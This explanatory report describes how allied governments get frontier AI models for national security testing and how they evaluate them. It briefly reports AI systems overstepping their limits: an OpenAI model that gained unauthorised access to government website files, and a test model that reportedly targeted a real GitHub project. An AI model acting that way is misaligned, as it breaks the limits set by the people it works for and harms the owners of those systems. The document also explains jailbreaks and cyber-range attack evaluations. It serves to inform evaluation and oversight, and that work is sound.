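# How allied governments assess frontier AI models for national security risk, and what AI tabletop exercises test

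## What the five governments agreed in Sydney

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Private companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build these models. A model that helps programmers find flaws in their own software can also help attackers break into other people's software. Several governments therefore test frontier models, sometimes before their public release, and some also rehearse what ministers would do if a test or an incident showed that a model was dangerous.

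The security ministers of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States met in Sydney on 25 and 26 August 2026 for their regular meeting, the Five Country Ministerial. In their communiqué (Five Country Ministerial, 2026), they committed to working with industry on access to frontier models. They also said they had discussed which characteristics of a model might call for extra government scrutiny, and had shared lessons from national AI tabletop exercises. They did not publish a list of characteristics, a threshold, a timetable or a report of any exercise. To understand what lies behind these statements, outsiders have to rely on what each government has published or done on its own, and the US government classifies much of its process.

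### Testing a model and rehearsing a response

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are the training, filters and account controls meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Evaluators may leave them on to see whether a determined user can get past them, or have the developer switch them off to see what the model could do without them.

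Safeguards matter less for an open-weight model because anyone can download its parameters (the numbers set during training), and the developer cannot enforce safeguards on the copies or withdraw the model. If a government discovers a dangerous capability after release, it has far fewer options than it would with a model that runs only on a company's own servers.

A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion in which participants decide, in role, how to respond to an unfolding fictional scenario. The Australian government publishes some for ordinary organisations to run. Its *Test your scenario facilitator guide* (2026) describes them as "guided discussion, not technical problem‑solving", open to people with no AI expertise. Those scenarios concern problems such as misleading outputs and supplier risk rather than national security. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety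 and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in the same format, in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played Cabinet members facing a simulated crisis.

People sometimes call both evaluations and exercises "testing". An evaluation produces a finding about the model, such as how often it completed an attack on a simulated network. A country can be good at evaluating models and still have nobody who knows what to do with the findings. An exercise therefore takes a finding as given and tests the government's response, for instance whether the official who received the result knew whom to call, or whether any department had the legal power to ask the company to wait. The *Australian Government Crisis Management Framework (AGCMF)*, from the Australian Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, lists coordination arrangements and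 escalation pathways among the things that crisis exercises test.

### A policy forum with the same members as the Five Eyes

The Five Eyes is an intelligence alliance that the same five countries created after the Second World War. Public Safety Canada's *International Forums* lists it separately from the Five Country Ministerial, which has been the main annual forum for the five security ministers since 2013. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet says the ministerial is "not part of the core Five Eyes intelligence-sharing arrangement" and concentrates on policy cooperation. The ministers first met in Monterey, California, and immigration ministers joined in 2016. Groups under them work on immigration, customs and borders, cyber security policy, critical infrastructure, aviation security, and research and development. The five attorneys-general have a parallel forum,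 the Quintet, which often meets jointly with the ministers.

Press reports blur the distinction between the ministers' group and the "Five Eyes" intelligence alliance. Daily Sabah reported the Sydney meeting as a meeting of the alliance, and its chairman, the Australian home affairs minister Tony Burke, came close to doing the same. In the *Transcript* of his closing press conference, Burke (2026) welcomed his counterparts "from the Five Eyes countries" and praised an intelligence-sharing partnership. Those counterparts were Markwayne Mullin, the US Secretary of Homeland Security; Shabana Mahmood, the British Home Secretary; Gary Anandasangaree, Canada's public safety minister; and Mark Mitchell, New Zealand's associate minister for national security and intelligence.

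A conversation among home affairs ministers about model characteristics is weak evidence, taken alone, that the five countries' testers exchange results. These ministers run borders, policing and domestic security, while the bodies that test frontier models for the American and British governments sit in other departments. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is in the US Commerce Department, and the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is in Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Technical cooperation also has its own channels. The British department announced in *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* that UK AISI and its Australian counterpart had agreed in May 2026 to share information on model capabilities and good practice in evaluation. Technology ministers signed that agreement.

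After the forum's 2019 meeting, the five governments published voluntary principles on online child sexual exploitation that companies could sign. Those principles would be a precedent if the governments wanted to publish a common list of model characteristics.

### Access, scrutiny and exercises

The communiqué's section on AI is three paragraphs long, and three of its sentences matter here.

In the first sentence, the ministers "committed to deepen collaboration with industry", including by "enabling timely access to frontier models". "Committed" is the strongest verb in the three sentences, but the commitment is to collaboration, and access is an example of it. The ministers did not say who should get access. They may have meant pre-release access, in which a government gets a model before the developer releases it to customers or the public. They may equally have meant that agencies,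 banks and utilities should get to use the best models to find holes in their own systems. The purposes they named, secure innovation and stronger cyber security, fit the second meaning somewhat better, and they did not mention evaluation or testing in this sentence.

Australia's conduct before the meeting also fits that reading, though not perfectly. In June, Capital Brief described Burke's department as the agency coordinating between Anthropic and Australian industry (*Regulators and security agencies sound alarm on frontier AI threat*). Yet iTnews reported that the same department had told government bodies they "do not need access to the most advanced frontier AI models" and had pointed them to patching and other basics instead (*Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*). The two positions are compatible, because an agency with unpatched servers gains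 more from patching them than from a better model. Still, the department does not seem to have regarded access as urgent for every agency.

The sentence does not bind any company, and the governments that would gain most from it depend on another government's goodwill. Earlier in the year, the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals. In September, about four weeks after Sydney, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until US authorities had reviewed them. *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, in Business Standard, reported the request, which a British official confirmed. In early October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that UK AISI was evaluating the latest models after all, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. According to *UK given access to safety-test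 latest AI models, minister says*, in The Indian Express, he added that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be clear-eyed about how permanent any such outcome is.

The September episode shows how vague the word "timely" is in the Sydney commitment. The word sets no deadline, and a model that arrives after an American review might still count as timely, so it is hard to say that the Americans broke the commitment.

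In the second sentence, the ministers "discussed" the implications of AI models for national security and public safety, along with "characteristics of an artificial intelligence model that may require additional government scrutiny". This does not commit the governments to anything. "May" leaves open whether any characteristic requires scrutiny, and "additional" implies an ordinary level of scrutiny, which the ministers did not describe. "Scrutiny" could mean anything from a technical test to a legal review of a release. "Characteristics" is broader than "capabilities" and could include how easily a model's safeguards fail, whether its weights are open or who built it, but that is an inference from the wording, and the ministers confirmed none of it.

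The United States has its own threshold for cyber capability, which officials set through a classified benchmark under Executive Order 14409. Nothing in the communiqué indicates that the other four countries have adopted or seen that threshold. The ministers said the aim of their discussion was "a coordinated response", so they may be preparing a common list. It is just as possible that they only compared five different approaches.

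Burke gave little detail on this. He told reporters that the conversations about AI had been extensive and that the nature of security talks would always limit what he could say. He spoke mostly about using AI against terrorism, drug smuggling and scams. He also said, without giving a source, that the time from finding a vulnerability to exploiting it had fallen from two and a half years to about 10 hours. He did not mention model characteristics or exercises. The journalists asked him about migration, a royal commission and backpacker visas, but not about AI.

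The ministers wrote of risks to national security from models "when used by malicious actors", which describes misuse by a criminal or a hostile state. That wording does not obviously cover a model that does damage without a malicious user. In September Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website, as Business Standard reported. A list of characteristics based only on misuse could miss the properties behind an incident like that. The ministers may well have discussed such cases, since they also referred to "public safety implications", which is a broad term.

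In the third sentence, the ministers said they "shared lessons from respective national artificial intelligence tabletop exercises". "Respective" suggests that each of the five governments had held at least one exercise, though the ministers did not quite say so. The wording also suggests that the governments held their exercises separately. The ministers named no exercise and gave no date, scenario or list of participants. They did not commit to holding more exercises or publishing the lessons.

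According to the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Five Country Ministerial*, ministers use each meeting to agree outcomes and set directives for the year ahead, which the communiqué summarises. By that standard the passage is thin, with only one commitment, which has no deadline, and two records of conversations. If the ministers gave their officials any further directive on model characteristics or exercises, the text doesn't include it.

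### What had changed since 2024 and 2025

The communiqué issued in London a year earlier (Five Country Ministerial, 2025) had no AI section. The ministers mentioned AI only in passing, as a technology that could help manage migration, a source of synthetic child abuse material, and a tool that both terrorists and counter-terrorism agencies could use. They did not mention frontier models, access to them, or exercises.

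The ministers had addressed the national security risks of AI before 2026, in the opening section of the Five Country Ministerial (2024) communiqué. They were worried about disinformation, malware, extremist content, deepfake pornography and child sexual abuse material, and they said they were sharing information on how each government was setting up frameworks to manage the risks.

Apart from malware, that 2024 list consists of harmful content that people make with AI. In 2026 the ministers considered the models themselves, asking which properties might justify closer scrutiny and how to get timely access. This shift matters because governments can police harmful content under existing laws after it appears, but somebody has to examine a model to assess its properties, preferably before release. The exercises were also new to the communiqués.

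### The cyber agencies' warning of June 2026

A warning two months before Sydney probably contributed to the shift. On 22 June the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026) said in a joint statement that they expected frontier models to exceed current industry expectations and to transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. The Five Eyes label fits this statement better than it fits the Sydney agreement, because five of the six signatories lead cyber security work inside signals intelligence agencies, such as Britain's GCHQ and the US National Security Agency. The sixth ran the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

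The agencies addressed company boards and executives, and argued that AI lowers the barriers for attackers and shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation. They recommended five practical steps:

- expose fewer systems to the internet and cut unnecessary access;
- patch faster;
- deal with old systems that no longer receive support;
- tighten control over who can log in to critical systems;
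- rehearse incident plans on the assumption that breaches will happen.

The agencies cited no test result, incident or data in the text to support these claims, and they named no model. Their forecast is also hard to check, because they did not say what would have to happen within those months or how anyone would measure it. These gaps matter most to anyone who wants to cite the statement as proof that frontier models need government scrutiny. They matter less for the advice, which the agencies themselves described as "not new" and which a sensible company would follow even if the forecast proved wrong.

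The agencies probably knew more than they published. In *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026), New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre said it was already using frontier models and working with their providers to understand the risks. A month earlier, in announcing its agreement with Australia, the British government had cited UK AISI research showing that AI systems were rapidly getting better at carrying out complex cyber-attacks.

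Unnamed officials gave Axios another reason for the warning, reported in *Behind the Curtain* (2026). They said that Chinese and Japanese models, which are much cheaper than American ones, had closed the gap faster than intelligence agencies expected. The agencies did not mention this in their statement, and an anonymous briefing is weak evidence of why they issued it. If the officials were right, though, some of the models that prompted the warning come from developers that may have no testing agreement with the five governments. An industry partnership like the one the ministers promised in Sydney would then do little to get those models evaluated early.

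## How governments obtain models for testing and share results

In the United States and Britain, developers supply unreleased frontier models to government testers voluntarily. The two sides agree on terms, the developer provides a version of the model, the testers run it for a limited time, and someone decides who may read the findings. Once an open-weight model is released, a government can test it without the developer's consent, but attackers and everyone else get it the same day.

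### The American agreements

CAISI announced its first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. It then renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. On 5 May 2026 it announced three more agreements, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

*CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), outlines the terms. CAISI can evaluate models before and after public release and do related research. NIST listed the purposes as sharing information, "driving voluntary product improvements", and giving the government a clear understanding of AI capabilities and of international competition. It did not list approving releases. As NIST described the agreements, CAISI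 can tell a company if it finds something alarming, but any power to stop the release would have to come from somewhere else.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of state-of-the-art models that companies had not released. The count shows that the agreements were in regular use. NIST gave it right after describing both pre-release and post-release work, but did not say how many of the evaluations took place before release. NIST also did not name the models or say whether any company changed or delayed a product because of a result.

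CAISI can also test in classified settings. One likely reason is that the questions can be as sensitive as the answers, and typing them into a model on a company's ordinary servers might reveal them to the company. To judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon, an evaluator has to know what correct help looks like, and that knowledge may be secret. The UK government made a similar argument when it founded its institute, writing that only governments can run national security evaluations because such evaluations "require access to very sensitive knowledge".

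NIST did not explain the technical arrangement, for example whether the developer hands over the model's weights or installs the model on a classified system and keeps control of it. The difference matters to companies because a thief who copied the weights could run the model without any of the company's filters or account controls.

Evaluators from across government may also take part in CAISI's tests, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists that CAISI convenes from several agencies. People well beyond the Commerce Department therefore probably read the findings, though NIST did not say which agencies receive full results.

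### Why testers want two versions of the same model

NIST said that developers "frequently" provide CAISI with models that have reduced or removed safeguards. UK AISI also ran a cyber evaluation of Anthropic's Mythos 5 in July 2026 without the safeguards that Anthropic uses on its general-release models, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

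If the ordinary release version of a model refuses to write code for breaking into a server, a tester learns that the safeguards worked on that request, but not whether the model could have written the code. Testing a version without safeguards shows whether it could. Security officials need to know this because safeguards may not always block such requests. A user may find a jailbreak (an input that makes a model give help its safeguards should have refused), a thief may copy the weights, or the developer may relax the safeguards for chosen customers.

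Testing the release version shows how much of the model's capability a real user can reach. Testers can try plain requests, then jailbreaks, and record how much skill and time it takes to get past the safeguards.

Testers need both the release version of a model and a version without safeguards. In a hypothetical case, the version without safeguards completes 60 of 100 attack tasks. The release version completes 2 when the tester asks plainly and 45 when the tester uses a good jailbreak. A tester with only the release version and no good jailbreak would report 2 and might call the model harmless. A tester with only the version without safeguards would report 60 but could not say whether the public was exposed. With both, the tester can tell the developer that the model is dangerous and that its safeguards stop casual users but not determined ones, which gives the developer a specific problem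 to fix before release.

A test result applies to one version of a model with one set of controls. Switching off separate filters to remove safeguards leaves the underlying model unchanged. But if the developer trained the model to refuse, it has to supply an earlier version or train the refusals out, and either step may change how well the model performs. The release version can also change after the test, since a developer can update its filters at any time. An ally that receives only the headline number can't tell which version and controls were tested.

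For some restricted models, the two versions are not very different. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 for approved partners only, and the model they use has relaxed safeguards, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Much of the protection comes from Anthropic's choice of partners, which no test of the model can measure.

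### Britain's access

UK AISI also tests models before release on a voluntary basis. Its director, Henry de Zoete, credited "trusted relationships" for its access in a letter to a parliamentary committee, quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Like CAISI, the institute works with both companies and national security officials, according to the AI minister's written answer to Parliament in March (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*).

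Until September 2026 these relationships worked well for the institute. A minister told the House of Lords in June that it had been "one of only a handful of organisations" with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In another parliamentary exchange, which Westminster Brief reproduced, a minister said that the institute had engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed models. Engagement does not necessarily include testing, so the remark does not establish that every company handed over every model.

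The institute also has far more money than its American counterpart. CAISI's successor, CAISSI, gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), which would put UK AISI at roughly $80 million. More funding lets the institute offer developers more, but it gives Britain no authority over American companies.

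In September, Anthropic did not give Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI. IT Pro, relaying the Financial Times, described this as the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Anthropic explained that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". At about the same time, OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before release, so Britain had not lost pre-release access altogether.

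The White House then asked that new models be withheld from the institute. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described it as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Mint, citing Politico, reported that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that this "has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

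That claim seems to conflict with the earlier record, since UK AISI had tested Mythos, Fable and Astra before their release. They could both be true if American testers always went first and finished early enough for UK AISI to test the models before release too. The official's reasoning makes some sense, because whoever first gets a model that finds software flaws can start patching before anyone else. But allies lose time to prepare. They still have most of a month if the American review ends a month before release, but no time if it ends the night before.

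On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped its request. Reuters covered the report in a story that the Straits Times ran as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), and said that representatives for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not immediately responded to a request for comment. But the report fits Narayan's statement earlier that month that UK AISI was evaluating the latest models after all.

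### What Australia, Canada and New Zealand get from partners

The other three governments have few frontier developers in their countries. They have less leverage with the companies than the US government and less testing experience than the UK government, so they rely on agreements with partners.

Australia signed its memorandum with Britain on 25 May 2026, while it was still setting up its AI Safety Institute. As well as exchanging information on capabilities and good practice in testing, the two countries aim to do joint research, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). The UK government's *UK and Australia agree deeper ties to tackle AI risks* adds that the two countries' institutes will share research findings. The memorandum also lays the groundwork for staff exchanges, according to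 Government Technology's *UK & Australia agree MoU on AI security risks*.

None of these accounts mentions giving Australia a model or sharing results on a named model before its release. "Information on capabilities" could cover such results, so the memorandum probably allows sharing them, though it doesn't promise to. Staff exchanges may be the most valuable part, because an Australian evaluator who spent a year in London would learn how to run the tests and might work on unreleased models if the developers' terms allowed it.

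Canada signed a memorandum with Australia in March 2026 on cooperation between their safety institutes (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada*, 2026). Its partnership with Britain dates from May 2024, and the two governments reaffirmed it in December 2025 (Government of Canada, *Canada and the United Kingdom strengthen ties on quantum and digital infrastructure*, 2025).

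The UK and Canada renewed their AI security partnership on 13 October 2026, two days after the Telegraph's report. In the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they said they would work together on security standards and hold regular exchanges on frontier capabilities, emerging risks and evaluation methods. They promised only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. They also said they would improve information-sharing, "including through appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting".

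That phrase is better evidence of a link between model testing and intelligence-sharing than anything in the Sydney communiqué. It means that two of the five governments intend to use existing secure channels to share some AI security information. They did not say that this would include test results, though results on a dangerous unreleased model are an obvious candidate.

Countries outside the Five Eyes can also work with UK AISI on methods. Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said in April that many countries wanted to learn from the institute after its evaluation of Mythos, and named France, Germany and Canada as partners (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). In November Britain and Norway said they would explore sharing good practice in testing, partly through their national cyber security agencies (Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom-Norway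 Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*).

New Zealand's arrangements are the least visible. It is not a party to any of these memoranda, and none of them refers to a New Zealand equivalent of UK AISI or CAISI. Its signals intelligence agency, the Government Communications Security Bureau, joined the June warning on AI and cyber risk, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies issued statement on cyber risks*. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre said then that it was working with model providers, which could involve some private testing. But the country has no publicly documented agreement for pre-release access, so its ministers probably depend on intelligence partners or the companies for information about unreleased models.

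### What the joint tests of agents found

Australia and Canada have also practised testing models through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies. Its third joint exercise, after those in November 2024 and February 2025, was about agents, which are language models that plan a task, use software tools and carry out the steps themselves. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists nine participants: Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The United States and New Zealand are not on the list.

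The participants mainly wanted to learn how to test agents, and cared less about the scores of particular models. They used tasks from public benchmarks and gave the models code letters. This made cooperation easy because nobody had to share a secret, but for the same reason the exercise provides little evidence about whether these countries would share results on an unreleased model.

Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which used about 1,500 tasks, 1,200 simulated tools and nine languages. Two models acted as agents, two others graded whether the agents had behaved safely, and people checked the grades. The agents passed about 40% of the time in English, slightly more often than in other languages overall, though not for every model or type of risk. The best combinations of model and risk passed about 60 to 70% of the time, compared with about 99% in an earlier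 exercise that tested conversation instead of agents. The two exercises used different models and tasks, so the comparison is only weak evidence that agents are harder to make safe.

The two AI models used as judges were not reliable enough to replace human graders. One disagreed with the humans about 23% of the time and the other about 28%, and they were more lenient than the humans in most languages. A government that receives a safety score from an ally should therefore ask whether a person or a model assigned it.

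UK AISI led the cybersecurity strand. Teams from the UK, Australia and the EU AI Office tested two open-source models on two public sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and Intercode. All teams began with the same settings: ten attempts per task, up to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) per attempt, and a temperature of 0.7 (which controls how random the model's output is). Each team then changed some of the settings to test the effect.

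Raising the temperature made one model less accurate and hardly affected the other. Doubling the token limit to 5 million led to almost no extra successes, although UK AISI warned that a limit set too low could lead testers to underestimate a stronger model. The testers found faults in the simulated computers on 13 to 40% of the tasks the models failed. These tasks could still be solved in other ways, but the faults may have made the models look weaker than they were.

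The exercise covered only two models and few variations, so its numbers won't apply to other systems. But they show that two governments could test the same model and get different results because they used different settings. Countries that want to use each other's results have to agree on the settings, or at least publish them, and the exercise was a step towards that.

It also roughly describes what each country's testers did. The Australians ran cyber evaluations themselves and helped check the fraud tasks. The Canadians translated tasks, graded results and analysed transcripts of the agents' work.

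### Where the route breaks

A government that relies on voluntary agreements can test only the models of companies that sign them. NIST and MeriTalk named five developers with CAISI agreements in May 2026, and Meta was not among them. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that Meta did sign the White House's voluntary accord in September, under which companies are to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. However, a company's auditor is not a government tester and may lack classified knowledge to use in its tests.

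The developer also decides how much access testers get. In November OpenAI described the "deep access" it would give four private evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research. Depending on the evaluation, this covers source code, training data, partly trained versions of a model, and conversations with the responsible engineers (IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). NIST mentioned no such access for CAISI. CAISI's testers may still get some of it, but based on the published descriptions, a private evaluator can get more access to OpenAI than a government can.

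The US government could keep a model from an ally, as its June export restrictions on Anthropic showed, but its own testers and the ally's still needed the developer's consent to get one for testing.

Neither NIST nor the British ministers said how long testers usually get, though Executive Order 14409 has a 30-day access window for the models it covers. A short window is a problem mainly because it makes models look safer than they are. In the joint exercise, someone had to read the transcripts to discover that faulty software had hampered the agents. A team with only a few days before a launch might have to skip that step and record the failures as a lack of ability. A quick test that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence of safety, although one clean success is enough to prove that a model is dangerous.

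NIST did not say who may publish CAISI's findings, or that a developer must disclose what CAISI tells it, so a company could presumably keep an unflattering result to itself. The American government now publishes little of its own accord. The Associated Press reported that by November the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that members of Congress had been asking why since August. The centre also had no permanent head, and two former officials, speaking anonymously, said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House has also kept its voluntary testing framework private since finishing it in August, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September.

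Britain has been more open. About a week after Anthropic announced Mythos in April, ministers told business leaders in an open letter that UK AISI had found the model substantially more capable at cyber offence than any it had previously assessed (UK government). Anthropic later gave the institute early access to Fable, so publishing an unwelcome finding did not end the relationship. But Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained that the institute took almost two months to answer his committee's July request to meet its staff, and then proposed a date when members were away.

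Classified findings are the hardest to share. By long-standing convention, an intelligence agency does not give a partner's secrets to a third country without the partner's permission. If CAISI told UK AISI something classified about a model, Britain would normally need American consent before telling Canada. The same document may also contain the company's confidential information.

The Five Eyes cyber agencies routinely exchange information about cyber threats, which is what their heads were writing about when they called their partnership "deep and transparent" in the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement on the AI shift*. Model evaluators mostly work outside these agencies. The Australian and Canadian safety institutes cooperate under a memorandum between industry departments, while Five Eyes channels connect intelligence agencies. A warning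 about a model could reach Canada's signals intelligence agency but not the evaluators who could check it, because they lack the clearance to read it. Evaluators with clearance may still receive only a conclusion, without the tasks, settings and model version they would need to repeat the test.

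## How dangerous capabilities are measured

Testers measure a dangerous capability in three main ways. They ask the model questions and grade its answers, give it a task in a simulated environment and check whether it finishes, or compare people who use the model with people who don't. Trials with people come closest to measuring the real danger, but they are slow. Testers can rerun a question set as soon as a new model arrives, whereas the largest public trial in biology took eight weeks in a laboratory, and its results took almost six more months to come out.

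### Question sets

Experts build a question set by writing questions about a dangerous field and agreeing on the correct answers. Testers put every question to the model under the same settings. A person or another model marks the answers, and the score is the share of correct answers.

A recent government example is DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that the company Scale AI developed with CAISSI, the successor to CAISI. The government chose chemistry as the subject. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, DualChem has 600 questions on topics such as molecular design and synthesis procedures. Experts curated the questions and PhD-level evaluators reviewed them. The questions are ambiguous, because the same process could make a useful material or a dangerous one, whereas earlier chemistry benchmarks concentrated on openly harmful requests.

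Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the set. They generally got about 50% of the questions right, and the best got about 67%. With 600 questions, the margin of error on a score of 67% is only about four percentage points, so the best models really are better at these questions than typical ones.

The 67% score is harder to interpret as a measure of security risk, because FedScoop reported no comparison scores for chemists or for novices with a search engine. The total also does not show which questions the models got wrong. One wrong step can ruin a synthesis, although a trained chemist might notice the error and carry on.

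Scale's research lead said the team wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get. Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with a model's help than without it. A question set can't measure that directly, since no novice takes part. A high score means the model can supply correct answers, but a novice would still have to ask the right questions, notice the wrong answers and do the laboratory work.

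Scale also compared the models' judgement of each question with that of experts. The two often differed on how serious the dual-use risk was, and models usually answered questions even when they had flagged them as potentially dual-use. Scale had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but did not find them. This finding concerns the models' safeguards, which a test of chemical knowledge alone would not measure.

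Scale keeps the data private so that developers can't train on it, even by accident. Its head of policy told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they do better on those questions than on new ones of the same difficulty. But keeping the data private also prevents outsiders from checking the questions. Scale builds testing systems for governments and companies, and it produced the published scores itself, so separate results from CAISSI would be useful.

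### Simulated tasks and cyber ranges

UK AISI measures cyber capability mostly by having models carry out tasks. Its smaller tests are self-contained puzzles in which a model must exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called the flag. Retrieving the flag proves that the model succeeded, so nobody has to judge an answer. The institute has 95 of these narrow tasks in four tiers of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

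A real attack involves many such steps in sequence, on several machines, and a mistake early on can block everything after it. To test for this, the institute uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks on which testers can try attacks without touching real systems. A typical test goes like this:

1. Engineers build the network and choose a goal, such as control of a particular part of it.
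2. They connect the model to a scaffold, a program that lets it run commands and read the results.
3. They set a token budget and leave the model to work alone.
4. When the model reaches the goal or spends the budget, they record how far it got, reset the network and start again.

The Last Ones is a range that simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimated that a human would need about 20 hours to complete all the steps. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts with up to 100 million tokens each. On average it completed 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

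Mythos Preview failed on another range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. The model got stuck in the range's ordinary office-style systems, so the test provided little evidence of how well it could attack industrial equipment.

In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of the same model. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, which no model had done before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Digital Watch had earlier reported 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5, a difference the May post did not explain.

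The institute then built harder ranges, including Zero Energy, which took five months to build and represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. Its network has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a route through it. The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

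On 1 December the institute reported that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest cybersecurity simulation. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* lists successes in 12 of 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, excluding one run that an unrelated fault cut short. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time.

| Reported | Range | Model | Completed | 95% interval |
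|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 74–100% |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 76–100% |

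GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours, the figure reported in headlines. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The median better indicates what an attacker could expect, though $168 is cheap enough that the difference between the median and fastest runs hardly matters.

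A setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended, although the models still had no login details. The result is therefore better evidence of what a model can do once it has a foothold than of whether it can get one. The error probably doesn't explain the gap between the models, since Sol presumably started from the same position and still failed. The institute plans to fix the error and to run separate tests starting outside and inside the network.

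### How much ten attempts can show

The last column of the table follows from the counts alone. A model that finishes 3 of 10 attempts does not necessarily have a true success rate of 30%. It might succeed half the time over thousands of attempts and have had an unlucky ten. A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well, and the Wilson interval is a good choice for small samples. If $p$ is the observed share of successes, $n$ is the number of attempts and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are:

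$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the formula gives a range of about 11% to 60% (0.356 plus or minus 0.248). For 6 in 10, it gives about 31% to 83%. The ranges overlap between 31% and 60%, so both versions of Mythos Preview could have the same success rate on The Last Ones.

Overlapping intervals do not prove that two rates are equal, so a direct comparison is useful. If the two versions were equally good, chance would still produce a gap of three or more successes about 37% of the time (by Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts). These two numbers alone therefore don't establish an improvement. UK AISI had further evidence of one, because the newer version also finished Cooling Tower, which the older version had failed to finish.

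With 100 attempts each, the same success rates would give intervals of about 22–40% and 50–69%, which do not overlap. However, each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens and take many hours, and evaluators may have only a short time to test a model before its release.

Three successes in ten attempts show that Mythos Preview can complete this simulated attack without human help under these conditions. Ten attempts are too few to establish that it succeeds 30% of the time, or that a model with six successes is twice as dangerous. If a model fails all ten attempts, the confidence interval for its success rate runs from zero to about 28%, so it might still succeed more than a quarter of the time.

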